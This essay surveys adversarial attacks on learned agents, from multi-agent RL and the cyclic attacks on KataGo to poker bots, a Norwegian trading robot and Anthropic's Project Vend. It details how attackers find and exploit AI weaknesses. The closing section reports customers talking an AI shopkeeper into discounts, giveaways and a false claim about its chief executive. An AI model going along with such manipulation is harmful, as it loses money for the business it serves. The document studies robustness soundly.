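Their attacker knows a great deal about the system, including its algorithms and the full state of the environment. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that attackers can often succeed knowing less. Earlier attackers with limited access had to record what the victims saw and did, then train imitations to practise on. A simpler attack that needs less information did as well or better in several tasks.

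### Training the victim against its attacker

Designers can use the same process as a defence, by training the victim against the adversary that beat it. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%. But a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to deal with ordinary blockers, while one trained against both kept most of its skill. An ordinary blocker still beat that second runner 57% of the time, about ten percentage points more than before.

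New adversaries trained against the retrained runners beat them at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original runners. The new adversaries lay on the ground and physically tripped the runners, so retraining had apparently stopped the runners from getting confused but left them open to tripping, a more ordinary weakness.

Peng and colleagues' StarCraft victims did worse. Retraining raised one team's win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered its win rate without attackers from 95% to 35%. With an existing defence for two-player contests, the victim won 82% of the time under attack on the simplest map, but 38% once the attackers had retrained with a different number of bystanders.

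Training against altered inputs can harm ordinary performance just as much. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained four simulated robots against the strongest input attacks. The robots' worst results under attack improved greatly, but their returns without attack fell by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the strong attackers, which make learning stall at policies that are safe but perform poorly.

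But systems trained against an attack can still perform well without one. Teams that Lee and colleagues trained against their attack won 93.4% of battles under it and 99.4% without it. Fan and colleagues' specially trained car completed 87% of its turns under the strongest attack and all of them without one, at a slightly lower speed than the standard policy.

*Long-tail* driving situations, such as aggressive cut-ins, are rare in recorded traffic but dangerous. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a way to train a driving policy for them. A generator based on real traffic proposes several paths for the surrounding vehicles, and the attacker favours those that the current policy would handle worst. As the policy improves, the generator targets the policy's new weak points, while a penalty keeps the generated paths close to realistic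 traffic.

Policies trained against an adversary drove better even in ordinary traffic, crashing in 15.9% of ordinary recorded scenes, compared with 20.9% for policies trained on recordings alone. Across five kinds of test, four of them adversarial, their crash rates averaged 24.0% and 32.0% respectively. In dangerous scenes from real driving logs, the rate of near misses fell from 90% to 63%. Policies drove worse when the adversary always chose the worst path than when it chose with some randomness, which fits Li and colleagues' explanation. Even the improved policies still drive far too badly for a public road.

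### Do the results carry over to larger systems?

Most of these victims are small programs in simulators. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity of networks with two layers of 64 units each. They found four-legged robots harder to attack than humanoid ones, and suggest that this is because the opponent controls fewer of the numbers that the victim observes, 15 instead of 24. If so, systems that take in more information might be more vulnerable. But they compared only two kinds of body, and a four-legged robot may simply be harder to knock over.

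The attackers could also practice as much as they wanted. On one StarCraft map, Peng and colleagues' bystanders needed about 2 million episodes. A fraudster without a copy of an airline's agent could not hold 2 million trial conversations with it. Attackers that can reason about what they see may need far less practice. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), the attacker studies records of past matches against a frozen strategy and rewrites its own strategy. The frozen strategies came from eight methods, and the results for all eight worsened in the early rounds. Ten rounds were enough to estimate how exploitable most of them were.

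These experiments provide little evidence about whether designers are right to leave known gaps open, because none of the victims had a gap that its designers had located and decided to leave. Gleave and colleagues describe the threat they found as previously unrecognised, and the robots' designers had used self-play to make them robust, so the gap was unknown. The driving research is closer to the case of an expected gap, because its developers know that recorded traffic contains few dangerous situations, even if they can't list the ones in which their policy would fail. The attacks on Go programs come closer to the case of a gap knowingly left open, and their victims were far stronger players.

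## What do the attacks on Go programs show?

KataGo is a program for the board game Go that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to a beginner. The opponent exploited KataGo's tendency to misjudge a kind of position that hardly ever arises in ordinary games. KataGo's creator, David Wu, had already seen Go programs misjudge such positions.

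### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

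A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in succession. Each player scores a point for every stone of theirs on the board and for every empty point that only their stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Before counting, human players agree which stones are doomed and remove them. The experiments used computer rules that skip this step and count every remaining stone as alive, except those inside territory so secure that its owner could pass forever without losing it.

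### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo has one neural network with two outputs. The first gives a probability for each possible next move. The second, its value network, estimates the chance of winning. KataGo learns both by playing against itself.

Before it moves, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations, and each position it examines counts as one visit. It starts from the current position and works down the tree, at each step following the move with the highest

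average value so far + α × (network's probability for the move) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n),

where N is the number of visits to the present position, n is the number to the move in question, and α is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network rates as likely but the search has barely examined. On the opponent's turns, the search does the reverse and follows the moves that look worst for KataGo.

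Without any search, the network that Wang and colleagues attacked plays at about the level of a weak professional. They estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move.

### A search that expects mistakes

Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, as Gleave and colleagues had done with simulated robots. Their main addition was *adversarial Monte Carlo tree search*, which runs the victim's own network to choose the victim's moves in the search tree. An ordinary search instead assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so it rejects any trap that a good player would avoid.

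Suppose a trap wins the game unless the victim plays at one particular point. An ordinary search scores the trap as a loss. If the victim's network plays that point only 2% of the time, the adversarial search scores the trap at about 0.98.

The attacker must be able to run the victim's network on any position, which anyone can do with an open-source program, but does not need to see the network's weights. The version of the attacker's search that needs the least computation treats the victim as if it played without searching. A more exact version repeats the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. The first version was good enough for the main results.

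The adversary's network was small, using about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. It started with random weights, and a random player loses every game against KataGo, so it gets no examples of how to win. Wang and colleagues solved this with a *curriculum*. The adversary began against early, weak versions of KataGo, whose developers publish their old networks, and moved to the next version when it won more than half its games. The second adversary's curriculum then raised the victim's search in stages to 131,072 visits, and most increases required a 75% win rate first.

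### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary secures one corner of the board and leaves scattered stones in the large area that KataGo surrounds. A human would call those stones dead and KataGo the easy winner. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The scattered stones are still on the board and count as alive, so KataGo gets no points for the empty territory around them.

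KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points, even though it was one move from losing by about 86.

One objection is that the adversary won on a scoring technicality, since human players would have removed the dead stones and KataGo would have won. Some people suspected that KataGo passed early because its training or settings led it to play in this more human way. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the optional human-friendly features and that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. KataGo's training varied the rules at random and gave them to the network as an input. The rules it lost under were at least as common as any other version, and Wu estimated their share of the training data at a few per cent, growing to 10% or perhaps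 20%.

This reply answers the charge that the researchers had changed the rules on KataGo, but it doesn't show that KataGo had played many games in which the rule decided the result. Two copies of a strong program probably seldom leave a large territory full of doomed stones and then both pass, so thousands of training games under the rule might include very few in which it mattered. The pass attack is therefore a real example of poor coverage, but a little search was enough to stop it. When KataGo had 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or 88% for the version with the more exact search. Neither version could exploit KataGo at 32 visits.

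Wang and colleagues also wrote a simple repair, which stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own completely secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The repaired program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 46% of games between the two. But in some positions, known as *seki*, whoever moves first loses stones, so passing is correct. Another adversary learned to set up these positions against the repaired program. This adversary lost to the original program, so the repair had created the weakness.

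### The cyclic attack

The more important adversary came from repeating the training against the repaired program. Its typical game goes like this:

1. The adversary places a small group that looks dead in an area KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring.
3. Over a hundred moves or more, the adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring, and the adversary captures it.

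KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the capture. In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, even someone who had played for a few months might have found a move that saved the ring. The technicality objection does not apply here, because the adversary captures the stones and would also win under human scoring.

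The attack also worked when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat any human:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search does help. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary, in which KataGo had made the losing mistake at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. After training against victims that searched more, the adversary set deeper traps, with an average of 8.4 moves between the decisive mistake and the capture, up from 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

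Training the cyclic adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, though a version trained with 7.6% as much already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits. A novice on the team beat both adversaries, and the cyclic one ranked as a beginner on the Go server KGS, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public. Wang and colleagues had therefore not simply found a way to train a better program with less computing. Timbers and colleagues, using a similar method, had beaten a copy of AlphaZero in 65% of games at 800 visits, but it is less certain that this copy was superhuman.

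People can also carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest bot available on KGS, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The method also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 100,000 visits. The trained adversary, which loses to beginners, did less well against programs it had never played, but it still won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

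The training that found this weakness took the equivalent of 2,223 days' work by one Nvidia V100 chip. But a good Go player who has read about the result can now steer a vulnerable program into a losing position in an evening.

### What did the developers know beforehand?

Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness when they trained the adversary, so they did not steer it towards cyclic groups. Wu already knew that some programs struggled with these groups. In *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum member, luigi, quotes an undated post in which Wu explains the attack and recalls testing ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero "a couple years ago" and finding that both had great trouble with cyclic groups. Wu writes that such positions were already a recognised source of misjudgements in programs of this type, and that the adversary was new only in playing for them automatically.

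They are also extremely rare. In comments on the attack, Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. The adversary, by contrast, created this situation in almost every game. It produced a ring or a near-ring even in all the lost games that Wang and colleagues examined.

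According to Wang and colleagues, people had not known that an opponent could exploit the weakness consistently. A position that a program misjudges is dangerous only if somebody can bring it about. Wang and colleagues also built an unusual board by hand that Black can win with a simple strategy, yet KataGo loses as Black 40% of the time when it plays both sides. An opponent might never be able to get KataGo into that position from an empty board, but people could have thought the same about rings before the attack.

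Wu could describe the kind of position in which the programs went wrong, so in that sense the gap was located. But there is no evidence that he had weighed the effort of fixing the gap against the risk and decided to leave it. He gave his account after the attack and doesn't mention such a decision. His remark that a better method was "presumably" not worth learning is about what training rewards, not about how he used his own resources.

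Wu's treatment of other weaknesses suggests that frequency did influence what he repaired. Go programs struggle with *ladders*, long chases across the board that beginners learn early, so KataGo has a hand-written module for them. They also misplay a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger, so KataGo's training includes many positions from it. Both come up in ordinary games much more often than large rings do. This fits the economists' rule that designers leave out what is rare, but Wu may also have had more pressing problems to fix.

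The evidence of a deliberate tradeoff is much stronger after December 2022, when Wu began adding positions with rings to KataGo's training. At first, only 0.08% of its self-play games started from these positions. Wang and colleagues describe this as a mild measure, meant to improve KataGo's judgement of rings while preserving its strength in normal games. From then on, the developers knew about the gap and limited how much training they used to close it.

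The other two weaknesses were probably unknown. Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the pass weakness earlier, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. Wu checked KataGo's older networks for a later weakness, the "gift" described below, only after other researchers reported it to him.

### Why did training leave the gap?

Wu's explanation starts from the design of KataGo's network, a *convolutional network* in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to count the group's liberties. A simple method is to pass a running total from stone to stone along the group, adding each stone's own liberties to it.

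This works for a group that branches like a tree, because the count stops at the end of each branch. A ring has no end, so the count can go round again and add the same liberties a second and third time. A ring with five liberties might then look as safe as a group with ten or fifteen. A correct method would need to track which points it had already counted, which would use more of the network's capacity. Small rings around a single eye cause no trouble, because a few layers can take in the whole shape and training games include many of them.

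According to Wu, the simple method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of natural games. When it miscounts a ring, the ring is often safe anyway. A better method would therefore have improved results in training very little, just as an airline's reward model would improve very little on average by judging forged promises correctly.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly what had happened. Breaking the ring usually corrects the misjudgement, even if the group inside it remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity in pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, one with an intact ring and one with a broken ring. A few channels in the 26th layer differed sharply, and later training on rings changed the same channels.

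Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether the convolutional design caused the vulnerability. They trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. It reached the level of a top professional. Without retraining, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. On a small 11 × 11 board, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% in a ring position that Black was winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

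A network can therefore have this weakness without passing information from neighbour to neighbour. The result is still consistent with the other half of Wu's explanation, the shortage of examples, because the transformer also learned only from games against itself. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play. They found that the transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it became stronger at ordinary Go.

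The transformer also lost a game to a professional who played the Flying Dagger opening, because its training had not included the extra positions that Wu had added to KataGo's. The weakness had seemed solved in KataGo only because of those positions.

### An exact objective and a wrong estimate

KataGo's objective, winning under the rules, was exactly right. The error lay entirely in its learned estimates of unfinished positions, so the attacks cannot show what happens when an adversary exploits an objective that designers chose despite its inaccuracy. They do show that an adversary can find and repeatedly exploit a rare situation in which an otherwise excellent estimate is badly wrong, and this lesson also applies to reward models.

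KataGo should also be easier to repair than a reward model, because a training game that starts from a ring position supplies the correct answer without new human judgements.

Tseng and colleagues argue that it should be unusually easy to make a system robust in Go. The programs are far above human level, an opponent has a limited set of legal moves, and the programs are built to beat opponents. But Go is harder than many real jobs in one respect, because KataGo has to respond to every position, while an airline's AI agent can pass a strange conversation to a person.

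### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers made the first serious attempt to remove the cyclic weakness. Wu spent hours choosing ring positions from the adversary's games and adding near-copies in which the ring had a different number of liberties or eyes. These positions' share of the training games later grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a per cent, as Go players online found more variants. By May 2023, the original adversary won 6% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 when KataGo used search.

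Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the repaired network at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings but built them in a different part of the board. Its win rate against the unrepaired KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so it had become more specialised.

Tseng and colleagues pitted adversaries against later KataGo networks. One adversary found the "gift" attack, which involves no ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one in return. But that recapture would recreate an earlier position, which the rules forbid, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids.

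In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and a new cyclic attack to the training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack won 0% of games at 512 visits, down from 91%, and the cyclic attack won 3% at 4,096 visits, down from 65%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger, more oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits after only 293 more GPU-days of training.

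They also tried a much more intensive defence of their own. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. While KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were against itself. With 256 visits, KataGo soon learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against. But the final adversary beat the final KataGo in most games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings of stones. Two other adversaries, trained without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, also found cyclic attacks.

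The table gives the results against each defence. The last column compares the total computing used to train the attacker and its victim, including any earlier networks either started from.

| Victim | Attack | Win rate | At a higher number of visits | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | Falls sharply above 1,024 | 6% |
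| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger rings | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, final adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, many stones left open to capture | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, begins by passing | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
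| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 78% at 65,536 | not given | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because its training was short. Tseng and colleagues put the original attack at 10% of KataGo's training compute instead of 14% because their estimate of that compute is higher.

### How much did the repairs achieve?

The defences made attacks harder, but none stopped a newly trained adversary. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that winning 90% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days of training, while 1,206 had been enough to win 94% against the original network. The larger-ring attack suggests that this estimate was too high. It won 75% of games against a stronger network after a total of 3,671 GPU-days, most of which had already been spent on the earlier adversaries it was built from.

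Across the nine rounds, training the victims to resist attack took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues nevertheless think the balance favours attackers, since each defence worked only against attacks the program had already encountered. A defender whose program is already in use has to deal with every variant, because an attacker needs only one that currently works. The defender's lower use of compute would matter more if there turned out to be few variants, and Tseng and colleagues think training on enough of them might eventually work.

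The repairs mostly raise the cost of finding an attack. Suppose a GPU-day costs $10. The 293 days behind the larger-ring attack would then cost about $3,000, which might deter a prankster but not someone who expected to win $10,000 with it. After that, each game would cost almost nothing. A designer who relied on such a repair would therefore need to notice the first few losses and respond before the attacker had recovered the cost of the search.

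Pelrine tried to copy the newer attacks by hand, with mixed results. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with the cyclic attack at 512 visits, but beat it on the third attempt with the larger-ring version at 4,096 visits. The gift attack worked when KataGo did not search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed, probably because a person cannot balance the rest of the board precisely enough.

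The training that made KataGo more robust also made it weaker in ordinary play. After nine rounds, it was about 107 points below the original on the Elo rating scale used in Go and chess, and the original beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits. The trained version was still far stronger than any human, so a designer worried about adversaries might accept the loss. KataGo's own developers had reason to use much less of this training, because their users mostly want the strongest possible analysis of normal games.

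The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, so their results do not show whether the weakness remains in the versions people use in 2026. One failed attack on those networks would not show that it is gone, because the first cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

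## What happened when people found gaps in poker programs, trading systems and an AI shopkeeper?

Until 2017, the developers of the best poker programs deliberately left out most of the bets that an opponent could make. They wrote the list of allowed bets, so they knew which ones were missing. That makes poker a better test of a knowingly accepted gap than Go, where nobody had chosen the original weakness. A share-trading robot in Norway may have been another such case, though its owner's reasoning never became public. Anthropic kept using an AI agent to run a shop after learning that customers could talk the agent into losing money.

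### Poker programs that knew only a few bets

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players hold two private cards each and share five more, which appear over four rounds of betting. At each turn a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the other player's bet, or raise by almost any number of chips. A player with 20,000 chips has about 20,000 possible bet sizes (*Search in Imperfect Information Games*, 2021). The version used in the annual competition for poker programs has over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points (Lisý and Bowling, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, 2016). The version with fixed bet sizes has only about 10¹⁴, and solving it took more than 900 years of processor time.

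Developers therefore gave their programs a smaller game to solve, called an *abstraction*. They grouped hands with similar strength and potential to improve, and allowed only a few bet sizes, usually set as fractions of the pot. An algorithm then searched for a strategy that no opponent could beat on average in the small game. During a real hand, the program looked up the most similar situation in the small game and played the strategy's move for it. The program's objective, winning chips, was correct, but it had maximised that objective in the small game instead of in real poker.

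An opponent who bet 12,000 might face a program that knew only bets of 10,000 and 15,000. The simplest solution is to treat the bet as the nearest one on the list, and an opponent can profit from that. Say the pot is 100 and the program knows bets of 50 and 100. If it folds to a bet of 100 half the time, an opponent who bluffs with a worthless hand breaks even, winning 100 as often as he loses 100. For a bet of 50, the program has to fold only a third of the time. Now the opponent bluffs with 80. The program takes this for 100 and folds half the time, so on average the bluff earns

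0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10 chips.

With a very strong hand, he bets 70 instead. The program treats this as a bet of 50 and calls 67% of the time, when it should call about 59%.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a better method in 2013, which chooses between the two neighbouring bets at random. Ganzfried gives the formula in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015). If the actual bet is x and the neighbouring bets are A and B, all as fractions of the pot, the program treats the bet as A with probability

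(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)).

For the bet of 80, this gives one third. In that third of cases the program folds a third of the time, and in the rest it folds half the time, so it folds 4/9 of the time overall. The bluff therefore wins 100 in four cases out of nine and loses 80 in the other five, which breaks even on average. The formula makes a bluff of any size between the two neighbours break even, provided the program already folds at the right rate to both.

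But that repairs only a single decision. If the program calls the bet of 80 but treats it as 100, it records the pot as 300 instead of 260, and it may measure every later bet against the wrong amount. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* calls this kind of translation "a Band-Aid on a bullet wound". In Ganzfried's own example, a program that recognizes only "no bet" and a bet of a quarter of the pot treats a bet of 100 into a pot of 500 as no bet one time in six.

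Researchers knew that they were merging bets, but they had no estimate of the resulting loss, which the economists' rule takes into account. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) says that researchers could measure how far a program fell short of perfect play in fixed-bet poker, and that a similar measure for no-limit would be useful. It proposes a smaller test game and expresses the hope that programs with only four possible actions will be highly exploitable in it, so that improvements show up.

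### What the missing bets cost

Lisý and Bowling estimated how exploitable poker programs are by building an opponent called *local best response*, which has access to the program's strategy. After each of the program's actions, the opponent works out how likely the program is to hold each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. It then picks the action that would earn the most if both players only called or checked for the rest of the hand. That assumption is crude, so the opponent's winnings are only a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

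They tested four programs from the competition and a fifth that did not group hands but could only fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything. The table gives each program's losses in thousandths of a *big blind*, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who always folded would lose 750.

| Program | Loss when the opponent could use only those four actions | Loss when the opponent had 56 betting options |
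|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| No grouping of hands | −536 | 2,403 |

All four competition programs lost more than four times as much as they would have by folding every hand. Yet the top three programs in the 2016 competition had finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind of each other. They had played against other programs of the same design, which didn't search for the gaps.

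The competition programs lost heavily even to bets on their own lists, so most of their losses came from grouping hands. For Hyperborean 2014, bets outside its list added nothing to the losses. The fifth program isolates the effect of the missing bets. The best possible opponent could win only 90 from it while keeping to the four actions, but local best response won 2,403 with a free choice of bets. Choosing at random between neighbouring bets reduced this only to about 1,981. Local best response still won 1,849 when limited to folding, calling, going all in, the smallest legal bet, and bets of two, four and eight times the pot.

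The designers could not have removed both simplifications, because a program that treats every hand separately uses so much memory and computing power that it can consider very few bets. Lisý and Bowling therefore concluded that poker programs needed a substantially different approach.

Any opponent can bet an unusual amount, but working out which amount to bet is harder. Local best response has to query the program for its action with every possible hand, and a batch of 1,000 hands with 56 options took up to eight hours. A human at the table can't do that, so these measurements show what a well-informed opponent could win, not what human players were winning.

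### Libratus computes the answer during the hand

A program can also avoid translation by working out a new strategy after the opponent makes a bet that is not on its list. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes how Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, did this. Libratus added the exact bet to its model of the hand, solved the rest of the hand from there, and repeated the process if the opponent made another unlisted bet.

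This is harder than in chess or Go, because the best play from a given point depends on situations that never came up. How often to call a large bet depends on which hands the opponent would have bet that way, and he could change that if he knew how Libratus would respond. A "safe" solution therefore has to ensure that the opponent can't do better with any hand against the new strategy than against the original one. Otherwise he could profit by steering play towards the newly solved part. Brown and Sandholm report that the method significantly outperformed translation. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) still described the randomised formula as the least exploitable known method that needed no computing during play.

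In January 2017, the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The professionals tried different bet sizes in search of weak spots. Each night, a supercomputer selected a few of the most important bet sizes they had used and computed proper strategies for them, so a weakness found one day might be gone the next.

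Libratus kept some simplifications. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020) notes that the program considered only a limited set of bets when it searched ahead. A winning margin also doesn't measure how exploitable a program is. Still, by 2021 *Search in Imperfect Information Games* called programs based on abstraction mostly obsolete.

### The traders who moved a robot's prices

Timber Hill, a unit of the American broker Interactive Brokers, ran a trading robot on the Oslo stock exchange. It was a *market maker*, which means that it constantly offered to buy a share at one price and to sell it at a slightly higher one, and earned the difference. In late 2007 two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, noticed independently that in some rarely traded shares the robot changed its prices after every trade, however small. Norges Høyesterett (2012), in *HR-2012-00919-A*,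 the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, describes what they did:

1. They bought a fairly large block of shares from the robot, which then raised both of its prices.
2. They bought a few more shares at the new price, without taking everything on offer. The robot withdrew the rest and raised its prices again. They repeated this until its buying price was well above what they had paid for the block.
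3. They sold everything back to the robot.

A hypothetical example shows why this was profitable. The robot buys at 99 kroner and sells at 100, and raises both prices by half a krone each time a trader buys. A trader buys 1,000 shares for 100,000 kroner, then five lots of 10 shares for 5,075 kroner in all. The robot now buys at 102. If it takes all 1,050 shares at that price, the trader receives 107,100 kroner and makes a profit of 2,025, including 25 from the small purchases. In practice, the robot lowered its prices as the shares came back, so the last ones sold for less. The traders also used the method in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price.

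They had to finish within a few minutes, before anyone else's trade disrupted the pattern, and they sometimes lost money. The pattern was easy to find. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age.

Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 of these runs and Larsen with 30. Veiby had made 243,000 kroner and Larsen 156,442 before brokers' fees, or about 5,500 kroner a run. In October 2010, Oslo's district court convicted both of market manipulation. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90 days, and ordered the confiscation of 165,000 kroner from Veiby and 105,000 from Larsen. An appeals court acquitted them a year later, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

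All five judges agreed that the trades met the law's definition of manipulation, because they sent misleading signals about demand and created artificial prices. They disagreed on whether the law was meant to punish such trades. Judge Webster, writing for the majority, concluded with some doubt that it was not. She relied on expert evidence that the market generally accepted this conduct. The two men had also traded openly, given no false information and done little harm to the wider market, and Timber Hill had since stopped the irrational pricing.

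Judge Tønder dissented. He saw no legitimate purpose in the trades, since the men had created the false prices only to profit from them. They could have told the financial regulator about the flaw, but exploited it for months instead. He also rejected the argument that they had simply outplayed a bad trader. A human who traded that way would soon notice the constant losses and stop, he argued, but the robot could not correct itself and the people responsible for it had not noticed. The frozen victims in Gleave and colleagues' experiments could not correct themselves either. Tønder also pointed out that the head of derivatives at a Norwegian bank, who was not involved in the trades, had complained to the exchange several times, and that price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's own products.

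Tønder described the flaw as a programming error that nobody at Timber Hill had detected, which would make it an unknown gap. Webster suggested, in general terms, that a firm might make a sound commercial decision to use a program that sometimes loses to people who study it, because a better program would cost more than the losses. This is the economists' rule, but neither judge cited evidence that Timber Hill had made that calculation. The case is therefore much weaker evidence about knowingly accepted gaps than about how an adversary exploits a simple rule, which it illustrates well.

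Larsen kept looking for such flaws. UBS, a Swiss bank, "forgot to set a bottom limit on one of their algos", he told the Financial Times in remarks quoted by AmCham Norway's *Norwegian day traders cleared of wrongdoing*. He bought some shares cheaply and refused when the bank called to ask him to reverse the trade.

### Customers who talked an AI into giving things away

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, put a version of the language model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and told it to make a profit. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves.

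The customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which covers roughly the first month, Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but customers talked it into issuing numerous discount codes and cutting prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. The cubes began as one employee's joke, but Claudius bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the shop's largest loss. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

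Anthropic suspected that this happened because Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to users' requests. Agreeing serves most users well, but it fails when the user is bargaining against the business the model is supposed to run. That situation was presumably uncommon in its training.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. It also made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* post (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour's arrival, free items fell by half, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on.

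Seymour, the chief executive, probably deserves little credit for the profits. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Better instructions and the research step seem to have helped more. Customers had also tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. One persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on the chief executive's name, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the real chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

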